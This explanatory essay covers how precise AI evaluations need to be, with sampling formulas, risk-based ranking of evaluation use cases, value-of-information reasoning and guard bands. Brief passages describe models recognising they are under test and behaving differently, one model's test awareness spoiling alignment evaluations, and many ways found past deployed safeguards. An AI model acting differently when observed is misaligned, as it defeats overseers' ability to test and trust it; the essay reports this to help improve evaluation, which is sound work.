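# Deciding which AI evaluations need high precision

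## How precise a measurement is and how precise it must be

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does in use. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, governments run them to look for dangerous abilities, and companies run them before they buy. In many evaluations, the evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, scores the answers and reports the average. That average is an estimate, because another set of similar tasks would have produced a somewhat different number, and a second run of the same tasks usually would too. Using more tasks makes the estimate more precise, but it also takes more time and money. No evaluator can measure every ability and every risk closely, so someone has to decide which results need to be precise.

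Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of 200 tasks in a test of writing step-by-step technical instructions. An office manager who wants a writing assistant compares that with a rival's 35%. With 200 tasks, either score could easily be off by six or seven points, but the rival would very probably still be worse. If the manager picks the wrong model, the firm can switch supplier next quarter. A government official uses the same 50% to judge how well the model could guide a novice through making something dangerous, and under the official's rule, a model at 55% or above needs extra safeguards before release. With a seven-point margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from 43% to 57%, so the official can't tell whether the model reaches 55%. If the developer is about to publish the model for anyone to download, nobody can undo a wrong decision.

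The manager and the official have the same data but different use cases. A use case is a decision or task that relies on an evaluation result, such as tracking a trend from year to year. Each of them has a threshold, the value of a measurement at which the decision changes. The official's threshold is 55%. The manager's is a gap of zero, where the rival becomes the better buy, and the measured gap of 15 points is far from that. The precision a user needs depends on how close the true value might be to the threshold and how serious a mistake would be.

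### Precision, validity and target uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, has settled terms for most of the ideas in this section. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes, defines measurement precision (entry 2.15) as the closeness of agreement between the values that replicate measurements give under specified conditions. For an AI test, this comes down to how narrow a range of values the data leave plausible. A range of 43% to 57% is imprecise, while 49% to 51% is precise. Because precision depends on the specified conditions, an evaluator who repeats a test on the same questions will report different precision for the same model than one who draws fresh questions.

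Machine-learning papers also use "precision" in a different sense, for the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct. Accuracy is a third concept, the closeness of a measured value to the true one. In its entry *2.13 measurement accuracy*, JCGM rules out using "precision" to mean accuracy.

The distinction between the words matters because two kinds of error behave differently when an evaluator collects more data. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) separates random errors, which scatter results unpredictably and shrink with averaging, from systematic errors, which push every result the same way and remain however often the measurement is repeated. In an AI test, a lenient grader that passes fluent but wrong answers causes a systematic error, as does a weak prompt that hides part of the model's ability. If the lenient grader marked ten thousand tasks,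 the resulting score would be very precise but still wrong.

Piano gives the standard rule for combining independent sources of uncertainty: square them, add the squares and take the square root. Under this rule, reducing one source can't bring the total below the size of any other. Suppose the official's test has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless sampling would give) of 3.5 points from the choice of tasks, and another 3 points of uncertainty about how lenient the grader is. The total is 4.6 points. Using ten times as many tasks would cut the sampling part to 1.1 points, but the total only to 3.2.

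An evaluation also needs validity, which the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a synthesis of AI safety research priorities drafted by Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio and six colleagues, defines as how well an assessment tool measures what it claims to measure. The same score can be valid for one user and not for another. If the office manager mostly wants marketing copy, a test of technical instructions may be a poor guide. The official needs to know whether instructions that look correct on paper would get a novice through real laboratory work, and adding more paper tasks to the test will not settle that.

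JCGM's entry *2.34 target measurement uncertainty* defines target uncertainty as an upper limit on measurement uncertainty, chosen according to how the results will be used. For the same test, the manager might tolerate ten points either way and the official only two. It makes sense to set the target before testing, because a user who has already seen the score can talk themselves into accepting whatever precision they have. A target also gives the evaluator a reason to stop paying for more tests, and some evaluators test in batches and stop as soon as they reach it.

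The limit in the definition applies to the whole uncertainty of the measurement, including bias from the lenient grader. An error bar computed from the scatter of scores covers only the random part, so a report of "plus or minus two" does not show that the measurement meets a two-point target.

### How many trials a target takes

The random part, at least, follows simple arithmetic. Take independent trials that each end in success or failure, with a true success rate p. The rate that an evaluator observes in n trials has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). A 95% interval, one whose method captures the true rate in 95 of 100 such experiments, reaches about z = 1.96 standard errors to either side. If h is half the interval's width, then h = z√(p(1−p)/n), and solving for n gives:

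n = z²p(1−p)/h²

| Half-width h | Trials at p = 0.5 | Trials at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

Because h is squared in the formula, halving the interval quadruples the number of trials, and narrowing it from five points to one multiplies the number by 25. The product p(1−p) is largest at p = 0.5, so a planner who can't predict the model's score can safely use that column.

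FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent test of typical size. Scale AI built its 600 chemistry questions with the US government's AI testing centre to measure how much models help with work that has both harmless and harmful uses. Models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. If the questions count as independent, 600 of them give an interval of about ±4 points, which is easily narrow enough to separate the best models from the middling ones but too wide to show whether a model at 67% is better than one at 65%.

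The manager can make the comparison somewhat more precise at no extra cost by giving both models the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures the difference between two models' scores on each question. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, so whatever makes a question hard for both models cancels out. In the invented example, separate task sets would put the 15-point gap at 15 ± 10. Giving both models the same 200 tasks would put it at 15 ± 7 if their results have a correlation of 0.5. This doesn't help the official, who is comparing one model with a fixed line.

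The formula fails when p is at either extreme. An evaluator who sees no failures would put p = 0 into it and get an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. The formula also becomes unreliable well before p reaches 0. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) credits Bowyer and colleagues with showing in 2025 that normal-curve intervals like this one fail on small benchmarks.

When an evaluation finds no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1−p)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1−p) ≈ −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, an evaluator needs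 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 4.7/n. Even a bound of one in 10,000 allows up to 100 failures a day in a chatbot that handles a million requests a day.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble actual use, because it bounds the average failure rate only over prompts like the ones tested. Someone who wants to misuse a model searches for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random. Entrants in a 2025 competition found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 random trials therefore learns something about how often the model fails with ordinary users, but little about how often it would fail against those entrants.

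### New items or more runs

Both formulas count independent trials, but many of the trials evaluators count are not independent. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Running the same questions ten times can therefore add information, but it does not give ten times as much independent data. How much the repeats help depends on where the variance comes from.

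Call each question or task an item. Let B be the variance between items, which arises because some are harder for the model than others, and W the average variance within an item from one run to the next. For I items run K times each, the variance of the average score is:

variance = B/I + W/(IK)

K appears only in the second term. More runs wear down W, while B/I stays where it was until somebody writes new items.

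If B = 0.15 and W = 0.10 for the official's 200 tasks, one run per task gives a variance of 0.25/200 and a standard error of 0.035. (For pass-or-fail tasks, B and W add up to p(1−p), here 0.25, so with K = 1 this is the earlier formula.) Ten runs per task reduce the standard error only to 0.028, and even infinitely many would reduce it only to 0.027. If the official instead used the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different tasks, the standard error would be 0.011. The interval around 50% would shrink from about ±7 points with one run of each original task to about ±2, which excludes 55%. Ten runs of each original task give ±5.5 points, which still includes 55% and leaves the official undecided.

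Those values of B and W are invented and, if anything, overstate the benefit of repetition. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* measured the correlation between repeated runs of the same item on a programming benchmark, which corresponds to B/(B+W), and found values from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the model, compared with 0.6 in the invented example. Unlimited repetition would reduce the standard error by about 23% at a correlation of 0.59 and by less than 3% at 0.95. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models handle second-language teaching using 1,000 tasks with three runs each, differences between tasks made up 85–92% of the variance.

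*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested the choice directly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance. At every budget, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation planned from a 30-item pilot. The planned allocation added new items first, then reworded the prompts once it had used all 200 items in the pool. At larger budgets, its error fell to half that of a strategy that only added items and had run out of them. Rewording therefore helps once items are scarce, presumably because any single phrasing of the prompt affects the results in its own way.

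The same problem appears when a language model does the marking. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. If the ratings have correlation ρ, N of them are equivalent to N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ratings, which never exceeds 1/ρ. On one answer-checking benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ones. Treating them as ten independent ratings would typically make the standard error 2.8 times too small.

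Adding new items also improves precision only up to a point. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits a benchmark score into contributions from the system, the item, the judge and their combinations. One of these is the tendency of a particular judge to favour a particular system. This tendency is the same on every item, so adding items doesn't reduce it, and only adding judges averages it out. The paper calls the field's habit of running more items "futile" against it. For the official, this is the same problem as the lenient grader, but worse, because the leniency may depend on which company's model is being tested.

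Repeated runs are the right choice only when the user cares about these 200 tasks and no others (say they are the 200 forms that the manager's office fills in). There is then no wider population to sample from, so the term B/I disappears, and the standard error is 0.022 with one run per item and 0.007 with ten. Evaluators often don't say whether they are measuring performance on the chosen tasks or on a wider population. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* lists hidden assumptions and the mixing of different measures of performance among the faults that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to correct in February 2026. The guidance itself, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), offers statistical models that split the variance into its sources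 and estimate how difficult each item is.

### What AI measurement still lacks

NIST houses the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre tests models before and after release and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Its staff therefore know the gaps from practice.

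Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* lists questions that the centre considers open. Some presentations of benchmark results have no error bars, and many reports that compare models ignore uncertainty. Many evaluations lack a human baseline, so a reader cannot tell whether a score of 67% is better or worse than a chemist's. Developers often leave out details that readers need to judge whether a result is valid. Most of the list, though, is about validity itself. Evaluators claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when they have measured accuracy on a set of maths problems, and they apply results to settings they never tested. Other open questions are how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and how to distinguish worst-case performance from average reliability. An evaluator can add error bars in an afternoon, but there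 is no formula for solving the other problems.

The centre has only begun to write guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that went out for comment, says that consistent practices are only starting to emerge. Another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how much AI adds to what a person can do and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI.

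In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) calls AI evaluation "a sort of wild-west" whose results cannot be compared. He adds that the system under test, unlike a metre rule, can change between measurements.

The *Singapore Consensus* also says that researchers have only recently applied metrology to AI risk, and that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It adds that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. In the official's case, where the line is at 55%, an interval of ±7 points means that a cautious official has to require safeguards for any model that scores 48% or more. With ±2 points, the requirement can start at 53%. Developers whose models score between 48% and 53% would save the cost of safeguards they did not need, and the public would lose no protection.

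That works for the part of the margin that covers sampling error. The margin also has to cover the chance that the test measures the wrong thing. The *Singapore Consensus* itself finds existing benchmarks and audits weak on this, because they may reward test-taking tricks, produce results that don't carry over to real use, or miss abstract traits such as deception. A large sample doesn't solve these problems, so it wouldn't by itself justify an official's decision to cut the margin to two points.

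Safety tests have, if anything, become harder to do well, because some models now recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). More runs would not have solved this problem. The worst behaviour that testers find is also only a lower limit on the worst that a model can do, so errors in safety tests tend to make models look safer than they are.

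An organisation with a limited budget therefore has to choose which evaluations justify spending on precision. Five approaches are in use, and few authors keep strictly to one. The first is to rank use cases by the harm a wrong result could cause, and to measure the top ones most carefully. The second is to identify which results could change a decision, and to spend no more on a test than the loss it can be expected to avert. The third is to weigh how much a test reveals about a risk against its burden in money, time, staff and intrusion on the developer. The fourth, a statistical approach, is to set a target uncertainty for each use case and test until the data meet it. The fifth, used by evaluators whose main fear is a hidden ability, is to bring out the model's best performance first and narrow the estimate afterwards.

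## Ranking use cases by the harm a wrong result could cause

Safety engineers ask for stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. An organisation can apply this rule to AI evaluations by listing the decisions that rely on them, estimating how much harm a wrong result could cause in each, and measuring most carefully where the harm would be worst. In the earlier example, the official would get a large, expensive test and the office manager would get a small one.

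NIST gives similar advice in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST says they should start by measuring the most significant risks and document any they can't or won't measure. It leaves each organisation to decide which risks are most significant. Medical regulators have a more detailed method for working this out.

### Influence and consequence

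Drug companies increasingly use AI to produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide when to trust that evidence. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) lays out seven steps for companies to follow. A company first defines the question it wants to answer, then the context of use, meaning the exact job the AI model will do and what other evidence will bear on the answer. Next it rates the risk of relying on the model, plans checks to match that risk, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for the job.

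The risk rating combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be, based on the severity and probability of the harm. The company rates the two separately, and the risk rises with either.

The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants, who would go home. The choice would depend only on the model, and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and overall risk are all high. Drug B is an injection sold in multi-dose vials, and an AI system checks images of every vial for the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication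 errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the AI system's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The rating determines how much the company has to show. For a high-risk model, the FDA advises stricter performance criteria and may ask for full details of the model, its data and its training. For some low-risk models it may ask for very little.

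The same two factors apply to AI evaluations if the test result replaces the model's output. The official relies on a single score, so the score's influence is high. Possible remedies are to use more tasks or to lower the score's influence, for instance by watching whether novices can do comparable but harmless laboratory work with the model's help. Drug B's batch samples lower the risk in the same way, although the AI system itself is no more accurate.

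The FDA's guidance is non-binding and appears to still be a draft. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's overview page, described it as a draft in June 2026. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had left the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

A similar method is already final. Regulators from several regions agreed on it, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), which took effect in the European Union on July 23, 2026. The FDA released the US version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), in June as non-binding guidance. M15 covers computer models in drug development generally, including machine learning. It uses the same two factors, and developers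 have to justify every rating in writing, but it leaves more to their judgment. When influence and consequence are rated differently, the more important one may determine the overall rating, so one developer could defend a high rating for Drug B and another a low one.

The FDA is considering a variant for medical devices that use generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper from August 2026, which has less standing than draft guidance. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper keeps consequence as one factor but replaces influence with what the device does, ranging from giving information to acting entirely by itself.

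### The engineering standard behind the method

The FDA took its two factors from V&V 40 (short for "verification and validation"), a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for computer models of medical devices. Engineers use these models to predict, for example, whether an implant will bend under load. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that the risk rating sets a goal for each of many credibility factors, such as how thoroughly the engineers have checked the code and how closely the model's predictions match physical tests. The goal is sufficient rigour, which may be well short of the maximum. The paper adds that a more precise model isn't necessarily more credible, because complex models tend to need more inputs, some of which may be very uncertain. For high-risk models, it calls an estimate of uncertainty essential,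 since a model can match an experiment and still be unreliable.

A recent application shows how much the standard leaves to judgment. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) considered two uses for one computer model of a metal plate for mending broken ribs. A manufacturer could rely on the model alone to show that extra screw holes don't weaken the plate, or could use it to supplement bench tests of plates with new shapes. A broken plate would do the same harm either way, so they rated the consequence medium for both uses. They rated the model's influence high where it stood alone and medium where it supplemented bench tests. For the supplementary use, they accepted errors of up to 10%, and the model came within 5% of the physical tests.

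V&V 40 has 23 credibility factors, each with two to four grades, and Park and Lee chose the grades by "professional judgment". They said they were aiming for the upper grades, but they settled for the lowest grade for both the number and the range of test conditions because they had examined only one condition. They could use the risk rating to decide how strict to be overall, but not to decide which factors needed the most strictness.

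They also applied the stricter set of grades to both uses, because work that meets a high grade also meets the lower ones. An AI evaluator with several users can save money the same way by running a shared test once to the strictest user's target, as long as the test is valid for all of them.

### Writing the use cases down

An organisation has to identify its use cases before it can rank them. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, March 2026) proposes starting with the people the system will affect. Its method, context specification, turns loosely expressed concerns into things an evaluator can measure. A team interviews staff and managers, reads policies and logs, groups the concerns it finds under named concepts, and lists what someone could observe to measure each concept. It then records the results in a Context Brief.

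Holmes and colleagues work through a hypothetical rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI to rank applicants for control-room jobs. One person asks whether the tool saves time or creates rework, which becomes a question about productivity. Another worries that staff will lose critical skills, which becomes a question about over-reliance. In the brief, recruiters are short of time and tend to trust the candidates at the top of the list. Its open questions include how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether anyone records it when they do. Someone would have to watch recruiters use the tool to answer these questions, because a benchmark of the ranking model can't, however many test cases it has.

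The brief doesn't contain final metrics, though, so the evaluator still has to decide how good is good enough. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, by Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for governments and AI developers, describes a procedure that leads to a threshold. The evaluator first names the decision that the test will inform, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. The evaluator then builds a threat model, an account of who could use the AI system to do what kind of harm, and narrows it to specific scenarios. In one of Irregular's scenarios, a talented programmer uses AI to write advanced ransomware and sells it to criminals.

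The evaluator uses the scenario to identify the critical capabilities, which are the skills that currently hold attackers back, that they find hardest, or that would let them operate on a much larger scale. Finally, the evaluator sets the threshold at the level where a capability becomes dangerous. Irregular wants a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure, to have a clear link to the threat, and to leave experts little room to disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Irregular calls the last requirement crucial because it would much rather have people argue while designing the test than after seeing the results.

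### One record per use case

Together, these methods supply most of what a catalogue of use cases needs. Context specification identifies the users and what matters to them, and Irregular's sequence gives the decision, the quantity to measure and the threshold. The FDA's decision consequence is worth recording separately for each direction in which an evaluation can err. In its discussion paper, the FDA considers tools that decide how urgently a patient needs care and, as Mondaq reports, asks how to weigh sending too many patients to urgent care against sending too few.

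The target uncertainty corresponds to the technical criteria that developers set in advance under M15 to suit the risk. A record also needs a deadline, because a result that arrives after the decision cannot inform it, and an expiry date, because AI systems and their uses change.

Here are two invented records, for a developer's release decision and a firm's purchase:

| Entry | Release of a model with hacking skills | Purchase of a document summariser |
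|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model to everyone, or limit its hacking abilities to vetted customers | Buy a subscription, or keep summarising by hand |
| User | The developer's release committee | The office manager |
| Quantity measured | Share of day-long hacking tasks on unfamiliar software that the model completes unaided | Share of summaries of the firm's own reports that need correcting |
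| Threshold | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of a wrong yes | Criminals attack hospitals and firms with the model's help, and nobody can undo the damage | Staff waste time on corrections until the firm cancels, after three months at most |
| Cost of a wrong no | Honest customers wait for vetting or go to a competitor | Staff go on doing work that a machine could do |
| Target uncertainty | ±5 points | ±10 points |
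| Deadline | Two weeks before the planned release | Last day of the free trial |
| Expiry date | Three months, or sooner if the model or its tools change | Contract renewal, or sooner if the supplier changes the model |

The two thresholds are equal, so the targets differ only because of the harm a mistake could cause. Suppose grading uncertainty is 3 points in both tests. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so the committee has 4 points left for sampling error (3² + 4² = 5²) and the manager has about 9.5. If the true rates are near 20%, the committee needs 385 tasks and the manager needs 68 reports.

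Since a wrong yes would be much worse than a wrong no, the committee might insist that the whole interval lie below 20%. A model would then have to score under about 15% for an unrestricted release. Writing 385 day-long hacking tasks would be a huge job, so the committee could accept a wider interval instead. A target of ±8 points takes only 112 tasks, but a model would then have to score under about 12%. The public would be roughly as well protected, but more harmless models would be restricted. The manager has no reason for such caution and can just check whether the score is above or below 20%.

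Each record covers only one use. If a hospital bought the same summariser for patient notes, a missed allergy could kill someone, so the hospital would need its own record with a much tighter target. The FDA attaches a similar warning to its database of use cases for drug-testing methods that don't involve animals. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* reports that listing a method in the database isn't general approval, because the FDA's conclusions may depend on the particular product, data and application.

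The summariser record also omits the risk that staff who have the summaries will stop opening the original reports and so miss the errors. Holmes and colleagues would probably have caught this. A test on 68 reports would show how often the summaries are wrong, but the manager would need a trial with real staff to learn how often anyone notices.

### Matching the test to the use

Government AI institutes have agreed on some advice to help outside evaluators fit existing tests to their purpose. The advice appears in *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators should first decide why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure, and only then look for a benchmark and check that it measures that.

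The network also wants test conditions to be as close to real use as practical. If a model will talk to customers, the prompts, conversation style and task difficulty should resemble what customers will bring. The statistic should also suit the question, such as an average for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk. For the manager, this means testing on the firm's own reports and taking an average. The committee cares more about how much a determined attacker could get out of the model, so the network would let the committee adjust the prompts until the model does its best, provided it reports results on tasks it didn't use to adjust them.

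The guide is less useful for the cyber record as a whole because it covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people, and the extra problems of testing AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. It also gives no rule for ranking use cases. Evaluators should balance statistical power against cost, but the network considers it an open question what those with little money should prioritise.

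### Objections to ranking by harm

Ranking by harm requires a common scale, and even specialists in the same field don't seem to share one. The FDA rates the consequence of a wrongly filled vial as high, because it could lead to medication errors. Park and Lee rate the consequence of a broken rib plate as medium, although the patient might need another operation. Each rating is defensible, but anyone who combined them in one catalogue would rank the vial above the plate only because different people had scored them.

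Three-point scales also lose a lot of information. The FDA and M15 both combine severity and probability into a single rating. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion and a one-in-two chance of losing $1 million might both be rated medium, though the expected losses are $10 million and $500,000. An organisation that can estimate such figures even roughly should record them next to the rating.

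A harm rating also depends on whose losses count. V&V 40, as Viceconti and colleagues describe it, treats lost revenue and a damaged reputation as adverse outcomes alongside harm to patients. At the rail operator, managers want to save time, frontline workers may fear being blamed for the tool's mistakes, and applicants want a fair hearing. Whoever ranks the evaluations has to weigh these interests, and readers can't tell from a rating of "medium" how they did it. A developer that wants to do less testing can also understate a score's influence by describing it as one input among many, even if its committee always follows the score. The FDA guards against this mainly by discussing the ratings with companies before they do the work.

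A severe risk may have no valid test. For example, a model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Most lists would rank this risk near the top, but a bigger sample can't rule it out if the model recognises that it is being tested. An organisation that has promised to measure its worst risks closely will be tempted to measure something easier and give it the same name. The International Network warns of a version of this, in which deciding to automate a test pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

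NIST tells organisations to document what they can't measure, so evaluators can write "no valid test" in the record. The FDA's two factors suggest that if the committee can't get credible evidence from a test, it should give the test less weight and rely more on other protections, such as limiting who can use the model. A precise measurement of the wrong thing could lead the committee to release a dangerous model.

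Even with a valid test, the severity of a risk doesn't determine how much precision is worth seeking. If the model completes 30 of the first 50 hacking tasks, it is so far above the 20% line that the committee would restrict it whatever the other 335 tasks showed. A committee that ranked only by harm would still run all 385 tasks. Under the value-of-information approach, the committee would stop after the first 50, and under the European principle of proportionality it would also consider the burden of continuing.

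The best reply to most of these objections is that organisations rank their evaluations anyway, if only by what they choose to pay for, and a written ranking can at least be challenged. Under M15, a reviewer who disagrees with a rating can dispute the stated reason for it. A critic who thinks the 20% threshold in the cyber record is too lenient can object before the test, and the committee can't quietly change the threshold after seeing the score. This reply seems right to me, but it depends on the critic being able to see the record.

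Holmes and colleagues caution that internal politics can limit what people are willing to write down, and that company records are often incomplete or out of date.

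## Spending on tests whose results could change a decision

The release committee could stop after 50 hacking tasks if the model had completed 30 of them. If the model had completed only 11, its score would be 22%, give or take 11 or 12 points, and the committee couldn't tell whether the model's true success rate was above or below the 20% line. A wrong decision would do the same harm in either case, but only the second result justifies more testing.

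In decision theory, the value of a test is the loss it is expected to prevent by changing what someone does.

### The value of information

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, begin with lists. The decision-maker writes down the available actions, the states the world might be in, the possible tests and the results each test might give. Every combination of action and state gets a loss, and every state and result gets a probability. The analyst then works backwards. For each possible result, the analyst finds the action with the lowest expected loss, and averages those losses according to how probable each result is. If a is the action, θ the state, z the test result and L the loss, the expected value of sample information is:

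EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E_z[minₐ E[L(a, θ) | z]]

The first term is the expected loss of acting immediately, and the second is the expected loss of testing first. The net gain from testing is the EVSI minus the cost of the test.

An imaginary test that always revealed the true state would give perfect information. If the right action in each state incurs no loss, the value of this test equals the expected loss from deciding immediately, and no real test can be worth more. Raiffa and Schlaifer use this value as a ceiling on spending, and point out that even a small sample often lowers the ceiling a lot. After 30 successes in 50 tasks, the committee's expected loss from deciding immediately is close to zero, so it should pay almost nothing for further tasks.

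Information that leaves the choice unchanged is worth nothing. Ronald Howard illustrated this in 1966 with a builder bidding for a government contract who could pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. The spy's report is worth the extra profit the builder expects from changing the bid.

Losses can be measured in units other than money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director choosing between an old drug and a new one who measures everything in patients cured, including the loss to patients who do worse because they took part in the trial.

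### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer has to release a model or withhold it. The loss is 100 for releasing a dangerous model, 20 for withholding a safe one, and zero for the right choice. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. An available test flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones.

Without the test, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 from releasing and 0.7 × 20 = 14 from withholding. The developer would therefore withhold, so perfect information is worth 14, the expected loss it would avoid.

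With the test, the developer releases a cleared model and withholds a flagged one. The chance of releasing a dangerous model is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, which adds 3 to the expected loss. The chance of withholding a safe one is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, which adds 2.8. The total is 5.8, compared with 14 without the test, so the test is worth 14 − 5.8 = 8.2.

This only works if following the test is the best response to each result. Releasing is better when 100p < 20(1−p), where p is the probability of danger, so the developer should release if p is below 1/6, or about 17%. A clear result lowers the probability to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.56) = 5%, and a flag raises it to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14) = 66%, so the developer should release after a clear result but not after a flag.

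If the chance of danger is only 1%, releasing has an expected loss of 1 and withholding 19.8, so the developer would release. A flag raises the probability of danger to just 4%, still below the 17% threshold for withholding, because the test flags far more safe models than dangerous ones. The developer would release whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Withholding flagged models anyway would raise the expected loss from 1 to 4.06.

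If the harm is 10,000 and the chance of danger is still 1%, releasing untested has an expected loss of 100, so the developer would withhold the model, with an expected loss of 19.8. Release now makes sense only if the probability of danger is below 0.2%, and a clear result lowers it to 0.13%. Testing first has an expected loss of 10 from missed dangers and 3.96 from false alarms, so the test is worth 19.8 − 13.96 = 5.84. If the harm is 100,000, even a cleared model is too risky to release, so the test's value falls back to zero.

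| Chance of danger | Harm | Release untested | Withhold untested | Test available | Value of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 14 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 19.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 19.8 | 13.96 | 5.84 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 0 |

Ranking by severity would put the last row first, although this particular test has no value there. In the two rows where the test has value, the developer would have withheld the model without it. The test is valuable in those rows because it allows the developer to release safe models, but it also slightly raises the chance of releasing a dangerous one.

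The test needs a different improvement in each row where its value is zero. At a harm of 100, it raises too many false alarms, and it would begin to have value if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 4.5% of safe models. At a harm of 100,000, it misses too many dangerous models and would have to catch more than 98.4% of them to have value.

### Guard bands

Many evaluations produce a score, and somebody has to decide which score should raise an alarm. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM guide republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, distinguishes a tolerance limit on the true value from an acceptance limit on the measured value. The interval between the two limits is called a guard band. Without one, an inspector who measures an item right at the limit has about a 50% chance of deciding wrongly.

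The committee used a guard band, or safety margin, when it required the whole interval to lie below 20%. A common width is twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the chance that an accepted item breaks the limit to at most 2.3%. The margin can also go on the other side of the limit. In an OIML example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit, so they should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more.

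The losses from a wrong release and a wrong restriction determine how wide the band should be. These examples assume that the committee knew little about the model beforehand, and that the harm is the same however far the model is over the line. If a wrong release has a loss of 100 and a wrong restriction a loss of 20, the committee can accept a one-in-six chance of being wrong about a release, which requires a margin of about one standard error. If the losses are 10,000 and 20, it can accept only a 0.2% chance, which requires 2.9 standard errors. The common margin of two standard errors fits a wrong release that is about 43 times as bad as a wrong restriction. When the harm from a wrong release grows a hundredfold, as it does here, the committee can either triple the margin or leave the cut-off where it was and shrink the standard error to a third. Shrinking it that much requires about nine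 times as many tasks if all the error comes from sampling.

Widening the margin does no harm until good models start to fail. In one of OIML's examples, 10% of a factory's resistors are out of tolerance, and inspectors set the acceptance limits slightly inside the tolerance limits. Of every 100 resistors, they accept 84, including only one bad one, and reject 16, including seven good ones.

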